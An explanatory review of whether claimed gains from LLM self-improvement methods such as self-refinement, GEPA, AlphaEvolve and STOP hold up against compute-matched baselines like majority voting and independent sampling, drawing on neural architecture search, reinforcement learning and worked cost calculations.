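# Do claimed gains from AI self-improvement survive compute-matched baselines?

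## Self-improvement methods and the baselines used to test them

In a self-improvement method, a language model works over its own output to try to improve it. In one of the simplest, the model answers a question, critiques its answer, and then rewrites the answer using the critique. Three rounds of this take seven calls to the model, where a call is one prompt and one reply: one for the first draft and two for each round. The final draft is usually compared with what the same model produces in a single call. If the final draft is better, the critiques may be the reason, but the method also used six more calls. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) gives the obvious alternative, which is to use the seven calls for seven separate attempts and return the most common answer. The usual comparison doesn't show whether that would have worked just as well.

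Researchers have built self-improvement loops around prompts, computer programs, and the code that runs a model as an agent, as well as around critiques. They often report large gains, but their loops use far more computing than a single attempt. Separating the effect of the method from that of the extra computing requires a compute-matched baseline, which is a simpler method given the same budget in a stated unit, such as dollars or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The choice of unit can affect the result. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that a request to edit an existing program must include that program in the prompt, so it uses more tokens than a request to write one from scratch.

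All these methods change only text: the model's draft answer, its instructions, or the programs it writes. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds to a given prompt, stay fixed. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative for adapting a model to a task, changes the weights.

### Four families of method

Self-refinement is the loop just described, and *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave it a standard form. The model writes a first answer. The same model is then given the task and the answer, and asked for feedback that points to something concrete and proposes a change. In one of the paper's examples, the answer is code that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, and the feedback recommends the formula N(N+1)/2 instead. A third prompt supplies the task and all earlier drafts and feedback, and asks for a new draft. The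 loop ends after a set number of rounds (at most four in the paper's experiments) or when the feedback contains a stop signal, and the last draft is the output. The loop uses no outside check. In Reflexion, a closely related method, the model first judges whether its answer is right and tries again only if it judges the answer wrong. The number of calls therefore varies by question, between one and ten in Mirzaei's setup.

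Prompt optimization revises the instructions that a system sends to the model with every question, rather than individual answers. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an optimizer that is a good example. It needs a set of example tasks and a way to score the system's output on each, and it runs as follows.

1. Start a pool that contains only the starting prompt, and set some of the example tasks aside as a validation set.
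2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the system with it on a small batch of the other examples, recording the scores, the model's reasoning and any error messages.
3. Show these records to a language model, which diagnoses what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same batch. If its average score is higher, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set. If not, drop it.
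5. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the best average score on the validation set.

GEPA's budget is measured in rollouts, where a rollout is one run of the system on one example. In step 2, GEPA draws at random from the prompts that hold the top score on at least one validation example, rather than always taking the best prompt found so far. It favours prompts that hold the top score on many examples, but one with a single unusual strength can still be chosen and developed further. Self-refinement makes extra calls on every question, whereas a prompt optimizer does its extra computation once, before anyone uses the system. After that, the finished prompt adds little computation beyond what its length requires.

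Evolutionary program search keeps a database of programs and uses a language model to edit them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the method through ordinary hill-climbing, which finds a good graph by starting with a random one, making small changes, and keeping those that raise the score. Evolutionary program search instead changes programs that generate graphs. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, and *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives its loop in six lines of pseudocode. The loop draws a parent program from the database, plus a few others as inspiration, builds a prompt from them, and has the model write an edit. It then applies the edit to the parent, runs the new program through the evaluator, and stores it with its score. Each new program is a proposal, and a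 search can run to thousands of them.

A person has to supply the evaluator, code that gives each program a numerical score. In circle packing, a standard test problem, the task is to place a given number of circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Checking a proposed packing takes a few lines of code, and the sum of the radii is the score. Novikov and colleagues restrict AlphaEvolve to problems whose solutions a machine can grade this way, which excludes anything that needs manual experiments. The evolved program may itself be a search routine. Georgiev and colleagues give each such routine a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, so one compute-heavy call to the model may start a search through millions of candidates that each take little compute.

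Self-taught optimizers apply an improvement program to its own code. The program around a model, which decides what calls to make and what to do with the replies, is called a scaffold, and a model can edit its code. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short "improver", which takes a solution to a task and a function that scores solutions, asks the model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is then given its own source code as the solution to improve. Each new improver is scored by the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of ordinary tasks, and the best one in each round does the improving in the next. This takes a lot of compute, because scoring a single candidate improver means running it, with all its model calls, on every one of those tasks. Zelikman and colleagues say this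 is not full recursive self-improvement, since the language model doesn't change. Systems that rewrite their own agent code belong to the same category.

### The simple alternatives

All the baselines rely on the fact that a language model can give different replies to the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and replies can vary when it is above zero. Independent sampling starts each attempt from scratch. For example, LLM4AD, a software platform for designing algorithms with language models, includes a method called *RandSample*, in which every prompt contains the task description and an empty function to fill in, but nothing about earlier attempts. Because no attempt depends on another, they can all run at once.

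The next step is to turn many attempts into one result. Random search scores every candidate and keeps the best, without using earlier scores to decide what to try next. When the candidates are prompts, this is called generate-and-select. A model writes many prompts, and the one with the best validation score is kept. Best-of-n applies the same procedure to answers to a single question. The model makes n attempts, and a scorer or the model itself picks the one it rates highest. STOP's first improver is close to best-of-n, except that its attempts all start from an existing solution.

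*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) adds a baseline between random search and evolution. This baseline, sequential conditioned sampling, generates a batch of programs, runs them, and then generates another batch with a random subset of the working programs in the prompt. It is useful because evolution both shows the model earlier programs and favours high-scoring ones, while this baseline only shows it earlier programs.

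Majority voting picks an answer without scoring any of the attempts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it as self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The model reasons through the question several times, a parser extracts the final answer from each attempt, and the most common answer wins. The method relies on the assumption that different sound lines of reasoning end at the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time. If the other 70% of its answers are scattered, the right one is still the most common. But if 40% of attempts reach the same wrong answer, that answer wins, and further attempts only make this more certain.

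Unlike voting, best-of-n depends on a scorer. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) separates repeated sampling into coverage, how often at least one attempt is correct, and precision, how often one can find the correct attempt among the rest. More attempts raise coverage but don't by themselves improve precision, so a scorer that can't tell right from wrong may return a wrong answer even when one of the attempts is correct. Some tasks come with an external scorer, such as unit tests for code or a proof checker for formal mathematics, which makes correct attempts much easier to identify. But tests can be incomplete and scores noisy, and picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the chosen attempt is. On other tasks, the only judge available is the model that produced the attempts, and it may repeat its mistakes when judging them.

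Voting needs no judge, but a program must be able to tell which answers match. Wang and colleagues therefore limit the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as sums or multiple-choice questions. It doesn't work for essays or long programs, because two of them will almost never be identical. Mirzaei's experiment compares voting with judging. The model generates eight samples and then picks the best, which takes nine calls in total. The experiment also takes a vote over the same eight samples, so any difference in accuracy must come from how the answer is chosen.

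A method can also include an external scorer that its description doesn't mention. If a self-refinement loop stops as soon as its answer matches the answer key, part of its accuracy comes from the key, which no user's system would have. Mirzaei therefore never shows any method the correct answer.

The families get their signal from different places, so each calls for a different control:

| Family | What changes | What guides the changes | Simple baseline for the same budget |
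|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refinement | One answer | The model's own critique | Majority vote, or best-of-n where a scorer exists |
| Prompt optimization | The instructions | Scores on example tasks | Generate-and-select |
| Evolutionary program search | A stock of programs | Evaluator code | Independent sampling, keeping the best program |
| Self-taught optimizers | The scaffold | Average score on a set of tasks | Repeated attempts with the starting scaffold |

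### How far repetition alone can go

Suppose that a model solves a certain problem with probability p on any one attempt. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1, the chance of at least one success is 65% in ten attempts and 52% in seven, which is the critique loop's budget. Additional attempts raise this chance even though the model learns nothing between them.

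The formula applies to one problem at a time, and an average over many problems can mislead. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a made-up example with two sets of three problems. The chances of solving each problem in a single attempt are 0.1%, 70% and 90% in the first set, and 5%, 10% and 25% in the second. The average single-attempt scores are 53% and 13%, so the first set looks far easier, but after twenty attempts at each problem the expected scores are 67% and 84%. Repeated attempts help a lot on problems that a model sometimes solves, but very little on those it almost never solves.

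Nor can one safely measure p on a few samples and put the estimate into the formula. When the true value is 0.1 and the estimate comes from ten samples, the formula's answer for ten attempts averages about 49%, well short of the correct 65%. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, avoid this bias by drawing a larger number of samples, m, counting the c correct ones, and computing

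1 − C(m − c, n) / C(m, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that n samples picked from the m are all wrong. They used m = 200 and considered up to 100 attempts. The measure usually goes by the name pass@k, with k for the number of attempts. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, it assumes that every attempt is an independent draw. Successive drafts in a refinement loop are not, since each one builds on the last, so the formula describes what the baseline can do and says nothing directly about the loop.

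Pass@k also describes a baseline with a perfect scorer, which Chen and colleagues compare to an oracle that already knows the tests and picks the best attempt. Choosing among the ten attempts at random instead lowers the chance of returning a correct answer from 65% to 10%, the same as for a single attempt. A real scorer usually performs somewhere between the oracle and random choice, but a bad enough one can do worse than random.

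Suppose a method makes ten calls per problem, has reliable tests to run, and raises a model's success rate from 10% to 60% on problems like this one. That is a sixfold improvement over a single attempt, but ten unaided attempts checked with the same tests would have reached 65%. The gain over one attempt therefore doesn't show whether the method's idea helped.

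## The view that most gains come from extra attempts

Some researchers go further and think that extra attempts account for most of the gains that self-improvement methods show. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, made this case for methods that work on one question at a time. (They are a different team from the one that introduced self-consistency.) In 2026 Gideoni and colleagues and Oved and colleagues made it for evolutionary program search, and Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, made it for prompt optimizers. Their shared argument has four steps:

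1. A new method usually changes several things at once. It has a new procedure, but it also has a larger budget, more candidates from which to pick the best, and often a prompt that contains more knowledge about the problem.
2. A larger budget, more candidates and a better prompt can each raise the score without any help from the procedure.
3. A comparison that lets all of these vary can't show how much of the gain came from the procedure.
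4. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever proposes the more complex method. They need to show that it still wins when everything else is equal.

Statisticians call this confounding. Several possible causes change together, so the data don't show how much each one contributed. Suppose a prompt optimizer tests 100 prompts on a validation set and keeps the best, while the baseline is one handwritten prompt. The optimizer would probably beat the baseline even if it learned nothing from the first 99 scores. Chen therefore uses generate-and-select as a control, to measure how much reflection or training adds beyond simple selection.

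The other confounds are easy to miss. Two searches that test the same number of programs can use different amounts of compute. Oved and colleagues found that a proposal from an evolutionary search used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample. Gideoni and colleagues point out that the developers of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, compared their circle-packing result with other systems' published results even though the prompts contained different hints. They also think that any compute used to tune a method's settings should count towards its budget, which published comparisons can easily leave out.

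The fourth step is a practical rule from Wang and colleagues, who would call a method effective only if it beats a baseline with the same budget. Otherwise, a user could get the same performance by spending the money on the baseline. The argument so far shows only that the methods haven't been proven to cause the gains. Experiments are needed to determine whether extra attempts produce most of them.

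### An early test on reasoning methods

Wang and colleagues gave each method at most 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Majority voting used its calls for 20 independent attempts. Reflexion made up to ten attempts with nine reflections between them. In multi-agent debate, six copies of the model answered the question, then read one another's answers and tried again for two more rounds, which took 18 calls. Voting usually beat both other methods on four of five datasets, which covered mathematics, common sense and questions that need several facts, and roughly tied with them on the fifth, HotpotQA.

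The debate results suggest a reason. Until the copies read one another's answers, a debate is independent sampling, so its accuracy matched voting's for the first six calls. After that, it improved more slowly than voting. The answers also became more alike with each round, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this made the copies more likely to settle on the same wrong answer.

They also found an exception in Tree of Thoughts, which builds a solution in stages and has the model rate the partial solutions and drop the weak ones. With GPT-4, it did much better than voting at the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24, even after accounting for its larger budget. But with the weaker GPT-3.5, voting did much better.

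This evidence is suggestive but imprecise. Mirzaei notes that Wang and colleagues used only 100 questions per dataset and gave no confidence intervals. Mirzaei estimates that, with that many questions, the intervals would be about plus or minus 3 to 8 percentage points. Many of the differences between methods are smaller than that.

### Random search in neural architecture search

The same dispute came up earlier in neural architecture search, where a program looks for a good layout for a neural network, meaning which operations it contains and how they connect. By 2018 researchers had built search methods from evolution, reinforcement learning and gradient-based optimization, but some of the random searches they compared them with were tiny. ENAS and DARTS were two leading methods. The ENAS paper tried one random architecture, and the DARTS paper tried 8 on one benchmark and 24 on another.

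In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search about as much compute as DARTS. Their version trained each random architecture briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated the process. It evaluated more than 300 architectures on the language-modelling benchmark Penn Treebank and more than 700 on the image-classification benchmark CIFAR-10.

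Scores on Penn Treebank are in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DARTS had reached 55.7, compared with 59.4 for its developers' own random search. Li and Talwalkar's random search reached 56.4, so DARTS still led, but by 0.7 points instead of 3.7. On CIFAR-10, its lead shrank from about 0.5 percentage points of error to about 0.25.

On Penn Treebank, the old random search and the new one each used two GPU days (two days on one graphics processor). The old search was a weak baseline because it used that time to fully train bad architectures. Matching the compute budget is therefore not enough if the baseline uses it inefficiently.

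Li and Talwalkar also combined random search with weight sharing, a technique from ENAS and DARTS in which all the candidate architectures use one set of weights, so testing each one takes little compute. This reached 55.5, slightly better than DARTS, which suggests that weight sharing mattered more than the elaborate search rules. But repeating the experiment with different random seeds gave 56.5, and this difference between two runs of the same method was larger than the gap between DARTS and plain random search. Most of the 12 recent papers they reviewed reported only the best architecture found, apparently from a single run, and none provided enough material to reproduce its results exactly.

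Lindauer and Hutter (2019) then published a checklist in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*. Under it, researchers should run random search for as long as their own method, show performance at different amounts of computing, and repeat each search several times. Lindauer and Hutter also recommend benchmarks such as NAS-Bench-101, which stores the training results of about 423,000 architectures. Researchers can look up a result instead of training the network, so a proper baseline takes almost no computing. Some researchers adopted the checklist quickly. For example, *Multi-fidelity Neural Architecture Search with Knowledge Distillation* (2020) goes through it point by point, including the comparison with random search.

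Better tests didn't always favour random search. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) tested it on NAS-Bench-101. Even with 2,000 trained architectures to choose from, random search picked one with an average test accuracy of 93.66%, against 94.18% for an oracle, which left room for a better method. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, explains why results vary. The best of k random architectures should be in about the top 100/k percent, so 100 attempts should find one in about the top 1%. If experts have already filled the search space with good architectures, the top 1% is nearly as good as the best. In some large spaces the gap is wider, and random search does badly.

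### Simple search in reinforcement learning

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) similarly challenged methods for controlling simulated robots. Its "random search" uses scores to decide where to go next, so it is not random search as defined earlier. It makes a random change to the controller's weights, tries the robot with that change and with its opposite, and moves the weights towards whichever did better, averaging over many pairs. The controller is a linear formula, whereas most competing methods used neural networks.

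Mania and colleagues tested the method on six standard tasks. Its best version learned to control a hopping robot in 1,973 trial episodes, while TRPO, a popular method, needed 10,000. On a walking robot it was slower, taking 24,000 episodes to TRPO's 14,250. They estimate that on the humanoid robot it used at least 15 times less computing than Evolution Strategies, the fastest competing method. Because the method needed so little computing, they could repeat each experiment 100 times, when three to six runs were typical. It succeeded about 70% of the time on five of the tasks, but only 20% of the time on the walking robot.

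Their comparison also has confounds. They took their competitors' numbers from earlier papers, and they tuned their own method separately for each task on the same three runs they used for the comparison. The 100 new runs partly make up for this. I think the safest conclusion is that the standard tasks were too easy to justify the complexity of the leading methods. That complexity may still help on harder tasks.

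Reinforcement learning researchers mainly changed their statistics, partly because other work had already shown that results varied greatly between runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explained how to calculate how many runs a comparison needs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games, for which most papers had used three or five runs. They found that CURL had looked better than DER, an older algorithm, because CURL's developers used a more generous scoring rule, and that DER did better when both were scored the same way.

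Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting intervals instead of single numbers and released software for computing them. Later guides give similar advice. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends showing how much individual runs differ, as well as the uncertainty in their average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a section on evaluation with multiple seeds.

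### Why weak baselines persist

Cost is one reason researchers still use weak baselines, even though the problem is well known. A researcher with a limited budget may prefer another run of the new method to a strong version of the old one. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues found that three to ten runs were still normal in reinforcement learning, since five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games could take over 1,000 GPU days. Program search is also expensive. Gideoni and colleagues spent more than $70 per mathematical problem on ShinkaEvolve and two simple baselines, and still ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each problem.

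Another reason is that many papers present a discovery and a search method together. Gideoni and colleagues give the example of AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues introduced together with the mathematical results and practical optimizations it had produced. A new circle packing that beats the old record is a real discovery, and readers can check it without knowing how anyone found it. But it doesn't show that the search method was efficient, which depends on how often the method finds such a packing, what it costs, and what independent sampling would have found for the same money.

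For example, suppose a search for a better packing costs $10,000 and sets a record, and nobody has ever spent more than $100 on sampling the same problem. The record may be due to the search method or to the extra $9,900, and the record alone doesn't show which. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good packing, but it does to someone choosing a search method for the next problem.

### What the view grants, and what would refute it

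The view's supporters accept that self-improvement loops can find better answers, prompts and programs than a single attempt does, but they deny that the added machinery explains most of the improvement. They also accept that it sometimes helps. Chen found that reflection and training kept an advantage on some open-ended and reasoning-heavy tasks, and recommends generate-and-select as a baseline, not as a replacement for other optimizers. Oved and colleagues found one task, a geometry problem about placing points, on which evolution kept a clear lead at equal token budgets.

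The view would be wrong about a method if that method reliably beat a well-designed simple baseline with the same model, budget, scorer and information in the prompt. Showing this would take enough independent runs to rule out luck, and a range of tasks to check that the advantage wasn't peculiar to one of them. Li and Talwalkar's "multiple of random search" is a useful measure of the advantage. It is how much more computing random search needs to reach the same performance. If sampling matches the method with 1.2 times the budget, the method adds little. If sampling needs 20 times the budget, or stops improving before it matches the method, extra attempts can't explain the gain.

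A tie is harder to interpret. Both methods may have reached the maximum score, or there may have been too few runs to distinguish a real difference from noise. So a tie supports the view only when there was room to improve and the experiment was large enough to detect an improvement.

Another test is to remove the part of the method credited with the gain and see whether the gain disappears. Wang and colleagues did this with Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24. When they replaced the model's ratings of partial solutions with random choices, performance fell steeply. Tree of Thoughts also beat voting at equal budgets. Together, these results are good evidence that the ratings produced gains on this puzzle, with GPT-4, that more attempts could not.

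## The view that feedback and accumulated changes add real gains

Researchers who built several leading search systems think a loop can reach results that no practical number of separate attempts would, because separate attempts discard what the model has already found. If one attempt solves half of a hard problem, the next has to start over, whereas a loop keeps the half that works and has the model work on the rest. A loop can also show the model what went wrong.

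### What a loop carries forward

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor at Google DeepMind, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Each FunSearch prompt contains two earlier programs, labeled version 0 and version 1 in order of score, and ends with an empty version 2 for the model to write. They believe the model makes little use of the problem's context but supplies varied programs, some of them slightly better than the existing ones. They think these small gains add up to a discovery because the database keeps them.

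AlphaEvolve can pass on solutions as well as code. For many mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues used it to evolve search routines, each starting from the best object that earlier routines had found. Early routines made large gains from random starting points, while later ones fine-tuned objects already close to optimal. A single routine written from scratch would have to do both in one time slot. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reports better results when each program starts from its parent's best solution.

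But a program that inherits a solution also benefits from the computing time spent finding it. In that matrix search, each program ran for about five hours on one GPU, so the tenth program in a chain could start from the result of 45 hours of optimization. For a fair comparison, a fresh program would need as much running time as the whole chain.

Agrawal and colleagues put more weight on feedback. When a program doesn't compile, an ordinary scorer gives it zero and discards the compiler's error message. GEPA shows the message to the model, which can then fix that fault. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) stores text feedback with each program's score. It also has a model periodically summarize which strategies have worked, and adds the model's advice to later prompts.

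### When keeping improvements must win

A simple calculation shows how large the advantage could be. Suppose a good solution needs five separate improvements, and each attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of making any given one. A fresh attempt makes all five with probability (1/20)⁵, so independent sampling needs 20⁵ = 3.2 million attempts on average. A loop that keeps each improvement needs about 20 attempts for each of the five, or 100 in total. (If every edit has a chance at all the missing improvements, and not only the next one, the loop needs about 45.)

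Edits can be more expensive than fresh samples. At the sixfold token cost that Oved and colleagues measured, 100 edits cost as much as 600 samples. More generally, let k be the number of improvements needed, p the chance of making each one, and c the cost of an edit in fresh samples. Independent sampling costs 1/pᵏ on average and the loop costs ck/p, so the loop is cheaper when

ck < (1/p)ᵏ⁻¹.

With p = 1/20 and c = 6, the average costs in fresh samples are:

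| Improvements needed | Independent sampling | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 120 |
| 2 | 400 | 240 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 360 |
| 5 | 3,200,000 | 600 |

When the solution needs only one improvement, the loop has nothing to accumulate, so it costs six times as much and gains nothing.

The result also depends on how hard each improvement is for the model. If a stronger model has a 50% chance of making each one, independent sampling needs 32 attempts on average to produce one with all five. The loop needs ten edits, which use as much compute as 60 samples.

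The figure of 3.2 million probably overstates how many attempts sampling needs, because the calculation treats the five chances as independent. A model that picks the right approach may get many of the details right in the same reply. If it picks the right approach 1 time in 20 and then makes each of the other four improvements half the time, sampling needs 320 attempts, while the loop needs 28 edits, equivalent to 168 samples. The loop is still more efficient, but by a factor of about two instead of more than 5,000.

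Feedback, by contrast, raises the chance that each edit succeeds. If error messages raise it from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5, the five improvements take 25 edits instead of 100. Feedback can also make a loop worthwhile when the solution needs only one improvement, but if each edit uses as much compute as six samples, feedback would have to raise the chance of success above 30%.

How many steps real problems need is an empirical question. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve made 15 edits to a program for finding faster matrix multiplication methods, changing its optimizer, starting values, loss function and settings. If each edit had a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in a given attempt, independent sampling would need more than 10¹⁹ attempts to make all 15 at once. But the edit history doesn't show that all 15 were necessary, or that the model couldn't have made several of them in one reply.

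Some searches accumulate few changes. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports that evolution using only the model's own knowledge raised the score on a molecular prediction task from 0.791 to 0.797. The best program came in the first generation, so independent edits to the starting program could have found it too. When the system also drew on outside research, the best program came in the fifth generation and scored 0.815.

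### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the model can find improvements one at a time, that the scorer rewards partial progress, and that the search doesn't get stuck.

Some changes help only in combination. Suppose two of the five improvements raise the score only when a program has both. The loop must then find that pair in a single edit, which takes 400 edits on average, and the other three improvements take 60 more. At six samples per edit, the total is 2,760 samples, still far below 3.2 million. But if all five work only together, the loop needs 3.2 million edits, which use as much compute as 19 million samples.

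A pass-or-fail scorer causes the same problem even when every improvement is useful by itself. A program with four of the five improvements gets the same failing score as a program with none, so the loop does not favor it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore recommend FunSearch for problems with a graded score. In 2023 they excluded theorem proving because they saw no clear way to give a partial proof a useful score. Text feedback may fill some of this gap, because two programs can both score zero while their error messages show that one got much further.

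The search can also reach a program that no likely edit improves. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance of leading to such a dead end, only 1 search in 32 finishes. Restarting stuck searches would still take only about 32 × 600 = 19,200 samples, but a search that never restarts can waste its whole budget.

There are signs of this in practice. Only 4 of FunSearch's 140 runs on one especially hard problem found the record solution, although some of the others may have run out of time. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to improve existing solutions to programming contests, raising scores by about 2.3% on average. They noticed that the new programs often stayed close to the old ones, and suggest that the search may have fitted too closely to its starting point.

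### The case for stored intermediate solutions

The usual way to guard against dead ends is to keep many programs, including some that are worse than the best so far. Lange and colleagues call these "stepping stones", because a mediocre program may contain an idea that a later one needs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument for agents that rewrite their own code.

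FunSearch divides its programs into groups called islands. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island. This automates the restarts in the calculation above. ShinkaEvolve favours programs with high scores but divides a program's weight by one plus the number of edited versions already made from it. A program with nine edited versions is therefore a tenth as likely to be chosen as a program with the same score and none.

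Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea on four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, changing only how GEPA chose the next prompt to revise. The starting prompts scored 48.8 on average. Always revising the best prompt raised this by 6.1 points, and working from the best four raised it by 5.1. GEPA's own rule, which also draws on prompts that are best on only some of the examples, raised it by 12.4. On an instruction-following benchmark, always revising the best prompt ended at 30.4, below the starting prompt's 36.9. These results are good evidence that the choice of what to revise matters. They don't show that revising beats generating prompts independently, because all three versions revised earlier prompts.

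Lange and colleagues also found that always editing the best program worked well at first on circle packing, but soon stopped improving. On the same problem, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, set a record among published methods by keeping only the best program so far and drawing many edits of it in each round. They found archives and other ways of encouraging diversity unnecessary. The results may differ because Beck and colleagues sampled far more programs. Their record took 14 rounds of 512 edits, or about 7,200 calls to the model, whereas ShinkaEvolve's main circle-packing run used 150 programs. With hundreds of edits per round, even an unlikely improvement may turn up. An archive may therefore reduce the number of samples needed without being necessary for a good final result.

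### The developers' own tests without evolution

The developers of several systems also measured the effect of switching evolution off. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* gives the most detail. The task was to find a full-size admissible set, a collection of 3,003 vectors that mathematicians use to build large sets of points with no three in a line. The version without evolution gave the model the user's original prompt every time and kept the best program. The versions with and without evolution each had five runs of up to about 2.5 million programs.

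FunSearch found the full set in two of its five runs, and the version without evolution never did. That difference alone is weak evidence, because if the two versions were equally good, both successes would still fall in FunSearch's group by chance about 22% of the time. FunSearch also failed in all five runs when it used another model, StarCoder. The average size of the sets is more informative. By that measure, Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that evolution was one of the two most important components, along with the skeleton, the fixed code that a person writes around the part that evolves.

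Another experiment kept evolution but replaced the language model with random, hand-designed code changes. After more than 50 million programs, every run had stopped improving and was at least 240 vectors short of the full set. Accumulating changes therefore wasn't enough by itself on this problem, because the edits also had to be good enough to lead to further improvement.

Novikov and colleagues ran a similar test of AlphaEvolve on the search for faster matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The version without evolution received the same initial program in every prompt. It did worse on both tasks over three runs, and the researchers call the contribution of each component they tested significant. They plot the gap but don't give its size in numbers. The horizontal axis is the "fraction of compute budget", and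 they don't say whether the budget counts tokens, programs or machine time.

The unit used to match compute is a problem for FunSearch's test too. The test matched the number of programs, but FunSearch's prompts contained two earlier programs and the baseline's contained only the user's original, so FunSearch probably used more tokens. If the same number of tokens would have let the baseline generate six times as many programs, it would have reached 15 million, but the test stopped at 2.5 million.

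Lange and colleagues compared three ways of selecting which program ShinkaEvolve edits in a circle-packing task. The version without evolution always edited the initial program, received no feedback, and made the slowest progress. Because it could neither build on earlier edits nor use feedback, the result doesn't show which of the two mattered. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares its full method with a simpler form of evolution and with no evolution. Only the full method beat AlphaEvolve's result for packing 32 circles. With 26 circles, the simpler form needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full method to reach the same result, so the details of an evolutionary search can matter as well as whether one is used.

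These tests may also have put independent sampling at a disadvantage. An example AlphaEvolve prompt includes a request for "a new idea to improve the code", and one of ShinkaEvolve's templates includes the instruction "Do not rewrite the entire program". Such instructions make sense in a loop, where each edit can build on the last. If the baseline received them too, each of its attempts made only a small change to a basic starting program, and no later attempt built on that change. A better baseline would prompt the model for the best complete program it can write, as Gideoni and colleagues later did.

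Beck and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between accumulating changes and starting again. The model always edited the original program in one method and the incumbent in the other. They matched the number of calls and ran each method three times. Editing the incumbent was clearly better on circle packing, but made no significant difference on a problem about sums and differences of sets. In their best runs, the top score came in round 14 for circle packing and in round 2 for the sets problem. This fits the calculation, since a loop can't gain much from accumulating changes if its best result is only a step or two from the start.

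## The view that the problem setup and the base model matter most

The first two views disagree about whether a loop beats repeated sampling. On a third view, this question matters less than the choices people make before any search begins, such as what form an answer must take, how to score it, what to tell the model about the problem, and which model to use. Gideoni and colleagues hold this view about mathematical bounds. They think the search method matters less than the form of the answer, which limits how good a result any search can reach, and the knowledge in the prompt, which affects how quickly a search gets there.

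### The uncertainty inequality

Their main example concerns functions and their Fourier transforms, which rewrite a function as a mixture of waves. Take a symmetric function f with transform f̂, where neither is positive at zero. Let A(f) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. A(f) and A(f̂) can't both be tiny. There is a largest constant C such that

A(f) · A(f̂) ≥ C

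for every such function. Nobody knows C, but the product for any particular function gives an upper bound on it, so the task is to find a function with a small product.

No program can search all functions, so someone has to choose a family. In 2017 mathematicians used

f(x) = (α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂) · e^(−πx²),

where the H's are Hermite polynomials, a standard family, evaluated at √(2π)·x. Every function of this form equals its own Fourier transform, which makes the product easy to compute. They reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve searched the same family and reached 0.3521.

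Gideoni and colleagues extended the family's sum from α₃ to α₇, which adds polynomials up to H₂₈ and so allows many more functions. They also rescaled the polynomials so that every leading coefficient is 1. The leading coefficient of Hₙ is normally 2ⁿ, which is over 268 million for H₂₈, and numbers that large made the calculation unstable. With both changes, independent sampling, sequential conditioned sampling and ShinkaEvolve all reached 0.3482 on a budget of $20 each. The reformulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve had.

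However, the old family left very little to search. The formulation requires f(0) = 0, which fixes one of the four coefficients, and multiplying the function by a positive number doesn't change where it is negative. That leaves two free numbers, compared with six in the new family. Almost any optimizer could handle two, so it isn't surprising that every method stopped at 0.3521. The example shows that a narrow formulation can limit every method, but it is weak evidence that search methods are interchangeable when there is more to search.

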